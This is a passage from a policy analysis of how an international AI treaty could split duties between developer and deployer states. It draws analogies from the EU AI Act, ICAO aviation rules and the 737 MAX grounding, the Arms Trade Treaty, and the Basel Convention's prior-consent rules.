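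Articles 16, 25, 26 and 27 are all postponed. The health ministry must comply by December 2027, but if its system is in service before that date and the design does not change significantly, the deadline is August 2030. The EU can already enforce its rules on the companies that train models, while most duties of those who use them do not apply yet. The EU attributed the delay to technical standards being late and national authorities being set up late. Many countries have less administrative capacity than EU members, so a treaty's deployment duties might need a longer preparation period than its development limits. The comparison is imperfect because the postponement also covers providers of high-risk systems, and the AI Act's rules for these systems are probably more detailed than a treaty's would be.

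### The same split between states

In a treaty, a developer state would take the provider's place and make its companies evaluate their models, secure the weights and report incidents. A deployer state would make its hospitals, banks and agencies use AI properly, and it would also have to police private misuse. The Act's obligations are triggered when a model is supplied to a market, so a limit on development would need an earlier trigger. The Act offers a partial precedent, since a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP, and this notice can come before training ends.

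The provider's duty to inform those downstream is harder to replace. A company in the EU has to describe its model to the firms that build on it, and those firms can complain to the AI Office if it does not. A developer state may not have this information unless its own law requires companies to hand it over. It may also want to keep some of it secret, particularly test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons, which foreign governments would most want to see. A workable rule might oblige the developer state to send every deployer state a basic safety file listing the model's known limitations and failure modes, and to share the dangerous details only with a few cleared officials. The rule should not exempt open-weight models, since importing states have nobody to contact when one fails. It also should not copy the Omnibus opt-out, because developer states could then escape the duty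 by declaring that their models are not meant for sensitive uses.

A treaty would also need a body to do the Commission's job. Under the Act, the Commission alone supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most deployers. With some exceptions, the Omnibus also gives the Commission's AI Office sole supervision of systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both the system and the model. If a national authority suspects one of these providers of breaking the rules, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must reply within four months.

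A treaty could copy this procedure without creating a powerful new institution. Each state would supervise its own companies, and a deployer state could ask a developer state to investigate a model and expect an answer by a fixed date. This would help with ordinary faults and honest mistakes. But if the developer state refused, the deployer state could do little except complain or block the model.

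Disputes over thresholds would be worse under a treaty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Under a treaty, the United States would argue on behalf of an American company, perhaps while holding a leading seat on the council that heard the case. This is another reason to prefer a fixed threshold without exceptions.

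A company that is both provider and deployer can owe both sets of duties without difficulty, because an outside authority checks them. A state with both roles would be checking itself. The US government, for example, would have to decide whether to withdraw a faulty model that its own agencies relied on and that earned American companies a great deal of money. The health ministry has a similar problem, since it certifies its own system and answers to an authority of the same state. The Act also lets each member state decide how far regulators may fine public bodies. But the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose financial penalties, whereas no comparable institution has authority over the United States or China.

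### The case for copying the Act, and the case against

The argument for the Act's model is that each duty falls on the party with the control and knowledge to meet it. Only the developer can test a model before release or guard the original weights, while only the ministry knows whether its staff read the system's recommendations or just click "accept". The bans that begin in December 2026 divide responsibility for one harm, non-consensual intimate images, in this way. A provider may not supply a system that foreseeably produces them unless it has reasonable safeguards, and a deployer may not use any system to make them. A provider is not in breach if its system is not intended to produce such images and users must make significant technical changes to get them. Governments could divide responsibility for AI-assisted cyberattacks similarly. The developer state would require safeguards, and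 the state where the attacker is located would prosecute.

The Act also lets smaller companies use simplified documentation and sets lower maximum fines for them, but they owe essentially the same duties as large ones. A treaty could similarly give poorer states simpler reporting and technical help, while still applying a training limit to anyone who trained a frontier model.

The argument against applying this split to states is that states, unlike companies, have no common government above them. The Commission's rules work on an American developer because it wants European customers and has revenue to lose. A small importing state has no such leverage, and neither it nor the Commission could order the United States to stop a training run. If the Act succeeds with foreign companies, that would show more about the size of the European market than about whether dividing duties by role works.

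This is a strong objection to relying on the Act for development limits, which would need some other form of pressure or mutual inspection. The objection matters less for deployment duties, which a government can enforce at home, but those duties depend partly on information from abroad. A ministry cannot guard against a failure mode that the developer found and its government kept secret. A treaty could make deployment duties conditional on receiving the safety file, but a developer state would then release every importing state from its duties by withholding the file.

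## Civil aviation: duties of the state that certifies an aircraft and the state that registers it

Civil aviation has divided duties by role among sovereign states for decades, with no body like the European Commission above them. The Chicago Convention of 1944, which has 193 parties, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency. ICAO's safety standards are in the annexes to the convention. The same standards apply to rich and poor states, although a state can notify ICAO that its own rules differ. A state's duties depend on whether companies design or build aircraft there, which aircraft it registers and which airlines have their main office there.

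### Four roles for one aircraft

Annex 6 covers the operation of aircraft and Annex 8 their airworthiness. The table shows how they divide the main duties for an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX.

| Role | Main duties | State in this example |
|---|---|---|
| State of Design | Approve the design; send safety information to states that register the type | United States |
| State of Manufacture | Make sure that each aircraft matches the approved design | United States |
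| State of Registry | Certify the individual aircraft as airworthy; act on safety information | Ethiopia |
| State of the Operator | License the airline; oversee its training and operations | Ethiopia |

The State of Design approves a design by issuing a type certificate, and an importing state need not repeat that work. Under ICAO's *Annex 8* (2022), each state may write its own airworthiness code or accept another state's. The State of Registry then certifies each aircraft. Article 33 of the convention obliges other states to recognize that certificate if the requirements behind it meet ICAO's minimum standards, as the training firm Sassofia (2026) explains. An airliner can therefore fly to dozens of countries without needing a new certificate in each.

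Under Annex 13, the state where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. The states that registered, designed and manufactured the aircraft, and the operator's state, may each send a representative. A country that builds no aircraft can therefore lead the investigation into the crash of an American-designed one.

### How a safety notice reaches an airline abroad

When a state first registers an aircraft of a particular type, Annex 8 requires it to inform the State of Design, so that the latter knows which states to warn about safety problems. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had to warn these states in November 2018, nine days after a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. Its emergency directive gave airlines three days to add a procedure to the flight manual for cases in which a faulty sensor made the aircraft push its own nose down.

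The directive directly bound American airlines but not Ethiopian ones. Ethiopia's aviation authority could adopt it unchanged, or assess it and take other suitable action. Ethiopian Airlines then had to change its manuals and brief its pilots, and the authority had to check that it did. A State of Registry must also have a system for reporting faults in larger aircraft to the organization responsible for the design.

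The State of Design owes other states only the information that it has found necessary for safe operation. Brazil examined the limits of this duty in a paper for ICAO's assembly, *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022). The duty does not cover most of the manuals and service bulletins that manufacturers publish. Airlines get these under commercial contracts, which political and economic decisions in several countries can disrupt. Many States of Registry nevertheless make the manuals and bulletins mandatory, so their rules depend on documents that no government has promised to supply.

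Leasing complicates the division of roles because airlines increasingly fly aircraft from foreign registers. ICAO's *Manual on the implementation of Article 83 bis* (2017) describes the split oversight that results. If an Irish leasing company registered an aircraft in Ireland and leased it to an airline in Asia, Irish inspectors would be responsible for an aircraft they rarely see. Article 83 bis lets the two governments agree to transfer some or all of the registry duties, including airworthiness certificates and crew licenses, to the State of the Operator, which relieves Ireland of responsibility for those duties. Other parties to the article must accept the transfer once ICAO has published the agreement or one of the two governments has notified them of it.

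A transfer works only while the governments cooperate. Bermuda had such an agreement with Russia for hundreds of aircraft. In March 2022, after sanctions made oversight impossible, Bermuda suspended their airworthiness certificates. It had the legal power to do this but could not enforce the suspension, because the aircraft were in Russia's hands. Russia put many of them on its own register, and its airlines kept flying them.

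### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing had persuaded the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

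The FAA's directive of November 2018 described the symptoms and the remedy but did not mention MCAS. Airlines learned about the software a few days later from a Boeing message, the kind of manufacturer's document that Brazil's paper places outside the design state's duty. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the estimate became public only a year later. Boeing had also withheld information from the FAA, including a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a catastrophic result.

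The second crash happened on 10 March 2019. China and Indonesia ordered their airlines to stop flying the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, the European Union and India were among those that followed on 12 March. That evening the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. Canada grounded it on 13 March, and the United States did so a few hours later, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

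These governments used two different powers. China acted mainly as a State of Registry when it grounded its own fleet. No Australian airline flew the MAX, so Australia used its sovereignty over its airspace to ban foreign operators' MAX aircraft. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with the duty to recognize foreign certificates, but nobody seriously contested it. The governments that acted early did not have to prove that the design was defective. If they had needed the FAA's agreement or an ICAO ruling, the aircraft would have flown for longer.

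In 2020 the majority staff of the US House transportation committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Importing states had already become less willing to rely on the FAA. The EU's regulator insisted on approving Boeing's design changes itself and reviewed other parts of the aircraft too. The FAA lifted its grounding in November 2020. Brazil followed within a week, but Canada and the EU waited until January 2021, and China did not approve the changes until December 2021. Canada and the EU also let pilots switch off a false stall warning, which the FAA's procedure did not allow.

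All four of these skeptical authorities oversee aircraft manufacturers. They had engineers who could question Boeing's work, and perhaps some commercial reasons to do so. Ethiopia could ground the aircraft as quickly as anyone else, but it could not have reviewed the design as they did. A state without an aircraft industry can reduce its dependence on the State of Design mainly by waiting for a second opinion from another capable regulator. Fewer governments have AI developers of their own, and the two largest are rivals. Public testing bodies such as the UK's institute may be the best substitute for a second regulator, if developers give them enough access.

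### Equal duties and unequal inspectors

ICAO audits each state's oversight system with a standard set of questions, 790 in the edition it used from 2022 to 2024. The score is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily. The questions on design do not apply to a state with no aircraft designers, so the score adjusts for a state's role but not for its income.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* shows large differences in average scores between regions. Region is only a rough stand-in for income, since ICAO's European region includes some fairly poor states in Central Asia.

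| Average score in 2024 (percent) | Europe and North Atlantic | West and Central Africa | Eastern and Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 85 | 83 | 74 |
| Licensing and certification | 83 | 58 | 64 |
| Continuing surveillance | 77 | 48 | 46 |
| Resolving safety issues | 70 | 36 | 38 |
| Airworthiness, all questions | 87 | 78 | 80 |
| Accident investigation, all questions | 64 | 50 | 44 |

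West and Central African states have nearly caught up with Europe in passing aviation laws, but they are far behind in inspecting airlines and making them fix the problems inspectors find. Over ten years, their score for resolving safety issues rose by only seven points, while their score for aviation law rose by fifteen. Airworthiness is a partial exception, perhaps because a State of Registry can rely on the State of Design for much of the technical work, whereas nobody abroad can inspect a local airline's maintenance records every month.

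Accident figures are consistent with this. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, according to airline industry data in 256 Business News' *Africa's aviation safety improves in 2025*. The North American rate was 1.68, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*. The African rate is based on only seven accidents, and poor runways and other conditions also affect it, so weak oversight explains only some of the gap.

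Audits probably help, but less than ICAO suggests. The global average audit score rose from 62 to 69 percent between 2014 and 2024. But when ICAO compared successive audits of the same state, it found 50 improvements and 39 declines, and the declines averaged 15 points. A state's score may fall because it loses its best inspectors to an airline, which can happen within a year.

Dividing duties by role has given nearly every country a compatible legal framework without a list of exempt states, but it has not made enforcement equal. An AI treaty would probably have the same result, with most deployer states banning misuse on paper and many rarely investigating it. Exempting poorer states would not give them the inspectors they lack, but money for staff might.

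### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modeled partly on ICAO. The organization would certify jurisdictions, judging whether a state's laws met international standards and whether the state could enforce them. Each state would license and inspect its own companies. The scheme would exclude military and intelligence systems.

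Trade restrictions would make the certificate valuable. Participating states would refuse goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified jurisdiction, and they could also withhold chips from such jurisdictions. The organization might require a state to write these restrictions into its own law before certifying it. Punishment would then be automatic and governments would need political will to stop it, whereas they usually need political will to punish each treaty violation. Trager and colleagues concede that the system could unravel if a few large markets left.

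As an example of what a certified state would have to do, they suggest requiring licenses for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, for companies that train large models and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. But at the chip speed assumed earlier, a data center with just under 1,000 H100s would need no license and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three weeks. The data center threshold would have to be much lower to cover the facilities of a company that trained such a model without a license.

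Certifying states instead of companies would leave inspections to national regulators, so fewer secrets would cross borders. International inspectors inside a leading AI laboratory could learn its methods and pass them on, deliberately or not. States without the necessary staff could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, while keeping the power to impose penalties. ICAO likewise lets states delegate oversight to regional bodies, although each state remains responsible for the result.

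The 737 MAX shows the main weakness of this approach. The United States had laws, inspectors and procedures that would pass almost any audit of a jurisdiction, and the FAA still approved a dangerous design. Trager and colleagues would allow states to run their own checks on foreign jurisdictions and companies, as the FAA does in aviation, which could remedy this. But an American AI company might refuse to give a foreign government the kind of information that the EU's aviation regulator demanded from Boeing.

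Trade pressure also works mostly against small states. The FAA can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO's standards. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that at the start of 2011 the FAA rated 22 of 102 countries below standard, which barred their airlines from starting new services to the United States. Losing the American market is a serious threat to those countries, but most of them have no comparable leverage over American AI companies. Certification could therefore push host states and minor developer states to comply, but it would put little pressure on the United States or China unless each feared losing access to the other's market or to Europe's.

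Enforcing an import ban would be difficult too. Officials can detain an aircraft when it lands, but customs officers would have no way to tell whether a foreign company had used an uncertified model to design a car part or write software. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A ban on hosted services from uncertified jurisdictions would be easier to enforce, though incomplete.

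### Which aviation duties would work for AI

No treaty contains the AI duties in this table. They are the closest equivalents to the aviation rules.

| Aviation duty | Possible AI duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The State of Design warns States of Registry | The developer state sends incident notices and the safety file to deployer states | Nobody knows everyone who has downloaded an open-weight model |
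| The State of Registry passes fault reports back | The deployer state reports incidents to the developer | Users may not notice a fault or be able to reproduce it |
| A state grounds an aircraft or closes its airspace to it | A state blocks a hosted model or orders local firms to stop using it | Downloaded copies keep running |
| The state where a crash occurs investigates | The state where AI causes harm investigates | The logs and weights are often abroad |
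| Article 83 bis moves oversight to another state | A host state lets the developer state oversee a data center | The agreement can collapse in a political crisis |
| The State of Manufacture checks each aircraft against the design | A regulator checks that a model is the version it approved | This is easy for a downloaded file, but a company can change a hosted model overnight |
| The State of Design issues a type certificate | None yet | Nobody has agreed tests that show a model is safe |

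Governments could begin with incident notices, since they can exchange them without agreeing on a definition of a safe model. The FAA's directive suggests how to write the rule. A developer state should have to disclose the cause of a failure if known, the workaround, and any official estimate of the risk. It should also have to send the notice before deciding whether the problem is serious enough to require action, so that reluctance to act doesn't keep it from warning others.

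The right to suspend use would need even less cooperation. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over data protection, without asking the United States. A treaty could protect this right by ruling out trade retaliation against a state that temporarily suspends a model after a serious incident. Suspending a model would become more disruptive as countries came to depend on AI. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, airlines had fewer than 400 in service and could replace many of the flights. A country whose hospitals and banks all run on one foreign model might not be able to go without it for even a week.

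A type certificate has no such simple equivalent for AI, because it rests on specific tests and calculations. An airliner's wing must bear one and a half times the greatest load expected in service, and everyone must be able to leave a full aircraft within 90 seconds using half the exits. Regulators worked out such requirements over decades, often after accidents. Even so, Boeing assumed in its safety case for MCAS that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, and they did not. AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the wing test, and people can use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never examined. If a developer state certified a model today, importing states would therefore be relying on that government's opinion.

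Aviation has also been able to learn from crashes because each one destroys a single aircraft and leaves time to ground the others. Incident notices and suspensions could handle AI failures that are similarly contained, but they would come too late for a model whose first failure could be catastrophic. Development limits are supposed to address that danger.

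## The Arms Trade Treaty: duties of exporting, transit and importing states

Aviation rules assume that the buyer wants a safe aircraft. A state that exports arms also has to consider whether the buyer will misuse them, as would a state whose companies sell powerful AI to foreign governments. *The Arms Trade Treaty* (United Nations, 2013), in force since December 2014, requires exporting states to assess this risk before each export. It covers eight categories of conventional weapons, from battle tanks to small arms, and some of its rules extend to ammunition and components. It does not cover AI models, so it can serve only as an analogy.

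A state's duties depend on its role in each transaction, not on its income. A country that imports tanks and exports rifles has an importer's duties for the tanks and an exporter's for the rifles.

### From prohibition to reporting

Article 6 applies to all transfers, which include export, import, transit, trans-shipment (moving cargo between carriers on the way) and brokering. A state may not authorize a transfer that would break a United Nations arms embargo or its other treaty obligations. It also may not authorize a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. This is hard to know because few buyers disclose such plans. Control Arms (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, argues that a state must still assess the risks to find out whether the prohibition applies.

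Article 7 covers the exports that Article 6 allows. The exporting state has to take three steps before it authorizes one:

1. It assesses whether the arms would contribute to peace and security or undermine them. It also assesses whether someone could use them for serious violations of human rights or of humanitarian law (the laws of war), for terrorism or for organized crime.
2. It considers whether it could reduce these risks, for instance through a joint program with the importing state.
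3. It refuses the export if an "overriding risk" remains.

The treaty does not define "overriding". An exporter could read the word as permission to weigh likely abuses against benefits for peace and security, and then approve a dangerous sale to an important ally. It could also take the word to mean any substantial risk that remains after precautions.

The next table compares the exporter's duties with those of the other states involved.

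| Articles | Exporting state | Importing state | Transit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 9, before the transfer | Assess the risks, and refuse if one is overriding | Give the exporter relevant information on request; regulate imports where necessary | Regulate transit where "necessary and feasible" |
| 10, brokering | Regulate brokers under its jurisdiction | The same | The same |
| 11, diversion | Assess the risk before export and try to prevent it | Take preventive measures and share information | The same as the importing state |
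| 12, records | Keep export records for at least ten years | Encouraged to keep records | Encouraged to keep records |
| 13, annual report | Exports | Imports | Nothing on transit |

The exporter's burden is much heavier than the importer's because only the exporter has to predict what a foreign government will do with the weapons and refuse the sale if it predicts serious enough harm. The importer mostly has to provide information on request. The duties differ because the exporter controls the weapons before shipment and can refuse to send them. It has little power over them afterwards, and Article 7 only encourages it to reassess an authorization when new information appears.

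Diversion means that arms reach someone other than the authorized user. To guard against it, exporters commonly ask for an end-use assurance, a document in which the buyer states who will use the arms and for what, and often promises not to re-export them without permission. Under the treaty, an importer may supply such documents and an exporter may demand them, but they are not compulsory.

### Parties, absentees and reports

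The treaty has 118 parties, according to Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026). Another 25 states have signed but not ratified it, including the United States, the largest arms exporter, which announced in 2019 that it did not intend to become a party. Of the 50 largest exporters, 33 are parties, 11 have only signed, 5 have done neither and one is unclassified. Russia and India are also not parties, according to Impakter's *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade*. China has joined, so only one of the two main states developing AI accepts the treaty's export assessments for arms.

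Importers have been slower to join, although the treaty requires less of them. Only 25 of the 50 largest importers are parties. Membership is also much higher in Europe, where 93 percent of states are parties, than in Asia, where 23 percent are.

Reporting has declined, but part of the apparent drop arises because states have had far longer to submit the older reports. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) puts the share of parties that filed their annual report at 87 percent for 2015, 69 percent for 2024 and 61 percent for 2025. Measured at the first conference after each reporting year, the share was 72 percent for 2015 and 54 percent for 2017, and it has since stayed between 54 and 64 percent. Secrecy is the clearer problem, as governments kept 8 percent of the 2015 reports from the public and 30 percent of the 2025 ones. About 50 reports for 2025 are therefore public, roughly as many as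 for 2015, although the number of states required to report has nearly doubled.

### British arms for the war in Yemen

Saudi Arabia has led a coalition against the Houthi rebels in Yemen since March 2015, with air strikes that have killed many civilians. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, went to court to stop the UK from licensing arms exports to Saudi Arabia. The judges applied the UK's own criteria, which forbid an export if there is a "clear risk" that someone might use the arms in a serious violation of humanitarian law. Political considerations cannot outweigh that risk, so the test is stricter in one respect than the looser reading of Article 7.

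In June 2019 the Court of Appeal, in *The Queen (on the application of Campaign Against the Arms Trade)* (2019), held that the government had acted unlawfully in one respect, by never trying to decide whether the coalition's past strikes broke humanitarian law. The government had relied instead on its close contact with Saudi officials and their stated wish to avoid violations. But if violations had continued despite British training and Saudi assurances, that would have been strong evidence that neither worked. The court told the government to reconsider. It did not suspend the licenses, and the campaigners had not asked it to.

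The government stopped granting new licenses for arms that Saudi Arabia might use in Yemen while it reviewed the alleged strikes. It treated every "possible" violation as a real one, found a small number, called them isolated incidents and resumed licensing in July 2020. In *Campaign Against Arms Trade v SSIT*, High Court judges Popplewell and Henshaw (2023) dismissed the second challenge. They asked only whether the decision was irrational and gave considerable weight to the government's expertise. One disputed incident was the 2018 bombing of a bus in a market, which reportedly killed about 43 people. The coalition's own investigators concluded that an order to abort had not reached the pilot in time. The judges found the government's classification of the strike rational, but gave their reasons in a secret judgment.

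The litigation forced an exporter to examine its customer's record but interrupted new licenses for only about a year. The treaty itself may be even harder to enforce in British courts. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the High Court declined to rule on Articles 6 and 7 in a 2025 case about aircraft parts for Israel because Parliament had not made them part of UK law.

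### Whether the treaty changed transfers

Evidence of change is stronger for national laws than for arms shipments. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, credits the treaty with prompting many countries to adopt or strengthen controls, but considers it too early to judge the wider effects. *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a paper from Geneva, found that national criteria on humanitarian law and human rights were nearly identical. Few parties had criteria on terrorism, organized crime or gender-based violence, although Article 7 covers all three.

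Most assessments of the transfers themselves are pessimistic. *Recapping CSP10 and the first decade of the ATT*, from Wilton Park, a British conference center for officials and experts, calls progress toward curbing irresponsible transfers "insufficient". A University of Manchester scholar argues in Udayavani that exports still follow demand unless a sale would be very damaging politically. Bromund and Mosley (2023) say in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, that the treaty cannot stop China from arming dictatorships. Their view is unsurprising because they oppose US membership, but it is compatible with the other assessments. None of these sources estimates what exporters would have sold without the treaty.

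One likely reason for the treaty's weak effect is that its parties rarely confront each other. According to Reaching Critical Will's *ATT Monitor, Vol. 16, No. 3*, specific transfers were a "forbidden topic" at treaty meetings until February 2024 because governments feared politicizing the forum. In aviation, by contrast, ICAO's auditors tell national authorities when their inspections are poor.

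### Hosted access for an interior ministry

Suppose an American company wants to sell another country's interior ministry hosted access to a frontier model, which the ministry would use to search and summarize police files. Under a rule copied from Article 7, the US government would have to assess the sale first. The main danger is that the police could use the model to find and follow dissidents.

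Article 7 fits this sale well because the buyer is known and has a human rights record, the purpose is stated, and the exporter has a chance to refuse. The US government could also reduce the risk by limiting access to named police units, blocking certain kinds of request and having the company keep logs.

Hosted access removes one of the treaty's weaknesses, because the company can cut the ministry off. An AI treaty could therefore require states to reassess, where the Arms Trade Treaty only encourages them to, and to suspend access if an overriding risk appears. The evidence might also be better, because an AI company may have a record of every request, whereas the UK had to reconstruct air strikes from intelligence and satellite images.

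Four features of AI would complicate the assessment:

- The company can replace the model with a more capable one under the same contract. The license would have to name a version or require a new assessment for major upgrades.
- No government could assess every customer of a large AI company. Individual licenses would be realistic for police forces, armies and intelligence agencies, and perhaps for a few very large private users.
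- The ministry could buy through a local contractor. Resellers would need a duty like the brokers' in Article 10, including a duty to name the final user.
- A power to withdraw access for abuses is also a power to withdraw it over a trade dispute, a danger that the 2026 suspension of foreign access to US models made concrete.

### An open-weight release

If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the exporting state has no buyer to assess and no importing state to question. It can refuse only once, before the upload. After that, anyone can make more copies, so the total number is never final.

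The overriding-risk test becomes almost impossible to apply as its drafters intended. If a model is capable enough to be dangerous, at least one of its many users will probably misuse it. A strict exporter would therefore refuse nearly every such release, while one that weighed the benefits to everyone else could approve nearly all of them. The knowledge test in Article 6 does not help, since a government may be sure that some crime will follow without knowing who will commit it. Diversion also loses its meaning, because there is no authorized recipient to divert the model from.

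Arms exporters have faced a milder version of this problem. In September 2024 the UK suspended export licenses for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, after concluding that Israel was not committed to complying with humanitarian law. It made an exception for F-35 fighter parts that it could not identify as bound for Israel, including those for a spares pool that many countries share. Ministers believed that stopping these parts would disrupt the whole F-35 program and damage NATO's defenses. In *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)*, Males and Steyn (2025) refused to let a challenge to the exception proceed. A further attempt failed that November (Court of Appeal, *The King on the application of Al-Haq*, 2025).

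The UK could not exclude one customer without affecting the others, and it chose to keep supplying them all. A developer state would be under similar pressure if its allies relied on an open-weight model. Its position would also be worse, because an open-weight model, unlike the spares pool, has neither a known list of customers nor a limited stock.

A license for open weights would have to depend on what the model can do, since the users are unknown. That is closer to a development limit than to an export control. A developer state could first require a period of hosted access, so that it had some record of misuse before making an irreversible decision. The record would be incomplete, because people who download a model can remove safeguards that a hosted service keeps in place, but it would be better than no record.

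### What an importing state could credibly promise

A promise is credible if the government controls the conduct it covers and the exporter can check compliance. The interior ministry could promise to restrict the model to named units, not to share its accounts, and to report misuse. It could also promise not to train another model on the hosted model's answers, which is probably the closest equivalent to diverting arms. Gulf governments have already made security promises in exchange for AI chips.

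The company could check some of this from account records and the volume of requests. To check the purpose, someone would have to read police queries, and few governments would let a foreign company do that. An auditor both governments trusted might sample the logs instead. If the ministry refused any check on purpose, there would be little reason beyond its past conduct to trust its assurance. Under EU guidance on arms exports, which Popplewell and Henshaw quote, officials should likewise consider a recipient's record and its capacity to keep its commitments, as well as its stated intentions.

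A government could promise to make specified malicious uses of open-weight models a crime, to investigate when another state sends evidence, and to make data centers identify customers who rent large numbers of chips. These are promises of effort, so another party could check whether the government had passed the laws and answered requests for help. No government could promise that nobody on its territory would misuse a model, and these promises would not settle whether it was legally responsible for harm that happened anyway.

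### Exporters' discretion and poorer buyers

Critics usually complain that such treaties turn the power of rich exporters into a legal right. The exporter assesses the buyer and decides what counts as an overriding risk, and the buyer cannot appeal. India objected during the negotiations that exporters could use the treaty to break supply contracts without consequences, and it abstained when the General Assembly adopted the text. The Yemen case suggests that exporters may also apply their discretion unequally. The British government gave Saudi Arabia, a rich customer and close partner, the benefit of the doubt, which it might not have given a poor country with a similar record.

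Thomas Countryman, the chief American negotiator, gave the standard reply in the Arms Control Association's *UN General Assembly Adopts Arms Trade Treaty In Overwhelming Vote*, saying the text achieved "a balance between the interests of importing and exporting states". Exporters could refuse any sale before the treaty. The treaty now requires them to assess each sale objectively and without discrimination, and it lets importers ask about pending licenses. The assessment also protects people other than the buyer. In the Yemen case, these were civilians in a country much poorer than either Saudi Arabia or the UK.

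The reply is right that importers would have no more protection without a treaty, but its argument on fairness is weaker, because a duty not to discriminate means little when nobody reviews the exporter's decisions. An AI treaty could partly fix this by requiring exporters to give written reasons for a refusal and notice before a non-urgent suspension, and by having a panel that included importing states review these decisions. The panel probably could not force the United States to supply a model, but it could publish a finding that a refusal had no basis in the treaty, which would give other importers a reason to look for a different supplier.

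## The Basel Convention: consent before shipment and the duty to take back

Under the Arms Trade Treaty, the exporting state decides whether a shipment may go. The Basel Convention (2025) also requires the importing state's agreement. The version cited here has been in force since January 2025. The convention regulates trade in hazardous waste and some other waste, such as household waste. Governments adopted it in 1989, after several scandals in which companies from industrialized countries dumped toxic waste in poorer ones. It had 191 parties in April 2026, according to *Country Status*, a table by Basel Action Network, which campaigns against the waste trade. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it.

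The central rule is prior informed consent. A shipment may leave only after the importing state has learned what it contains and agreed in writing.

### A shipment from Thailand to Japan

Suppose a Thai company wants to send old circuit boards containing lead to a smelter in Japan, on a ship that stops in Vietnam. All three countries are parties to the convention, and Thailand has the exporting state's duties even though Japan is much richer.

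Under Article 6, Thailand must notify the Japanese and Vietnamese authorities in writing, or make the company do so. Japan can consent, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information. Thailand may not let the shipment start until it has confirmation of Japan's consent and of a contract that commits the smelter to sound treatment of the waste. If Japan never answers, the boards stay in Thailand. The shipment also needs written consent from Vietnam, unless Vietnam has told the other parties that it does not require such consent for transit. In that case, Thailand may let the shipment go ahead if Vietnam has not responded within 60 days.

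A movement document travels with the boards, and everyone who takes charge of them signs it. The smelter reports to the exporter and the Thai authority when the boards arrive and again when it has processed them. For regular shipments of the same waste along the same route, the governments can agree to a single notification covering up to twelve months.

Thailand remains responsible after Japan consents. It must stop the export if it has reason to believe that the smelter will mishandle the boards, and Japan must refuse the import on the same ground. Thailand's duty is a narrower version of the arms exporter's risk assessment. If something goes wrong later, Articles 8 and 9 determine who has to deal with the waste.

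| What went wrong | Who must act | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| All the states consented, but the companies cannot complete the contract | The exporting state has the waste taken back, unless someone can arrange another sound way to dispose of it | 90 days |
| The shipment was illegal because of the exporter or the waste's producer | The exporting state has it taken back or, if that is impracticable, disposed of properly elsewhere | 30 days |
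| The shipment was illegal because of the importer or the disposal company | The importing state makes sure of sound disposal | 30 days |
| The shipment was illegal and nobody can establish whose fault it was | The states cooperate on disposal | As soon as possible |

A shipment is illegal if it lacks notice or consent, if someone obtained the consent by fraud, if the cargo differs materially from the documents, or if it ends in deliberate dumping.

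Article 4 forbids parties to trade these wastes with non-parties, which gives states a reason to join. Article 11 makes an exception for separate agreements that require equally sound treatment. The United States uses one to trade waste with other members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

### The Ban Amendment

According to the Basel Action Network, many poorer states sought a ban on waste exports from rich countries to poor ones during the negotiations, rather than only a right to refuse them, but the United States and some other developed countries blocked it. African governments walked out, and in 1991 they adopted their own treaty, the Bamako Convention, which prohibits imports of hazardous waste into Africa.

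In 1995 the parties to the Basel Convention adopted the Ban Amendment, which requires states listed in Annex VII to ban hazardous waste exports to all other states, whether for disposal or recycling. In the certified text, reprinted by the UK government (2024), the annex lists the members of the OECD and the European Community (now the EU), plus Liechtenstein. The amendment thus added wealth as a second criterion in a treaty that otherwise assigned duties by role.

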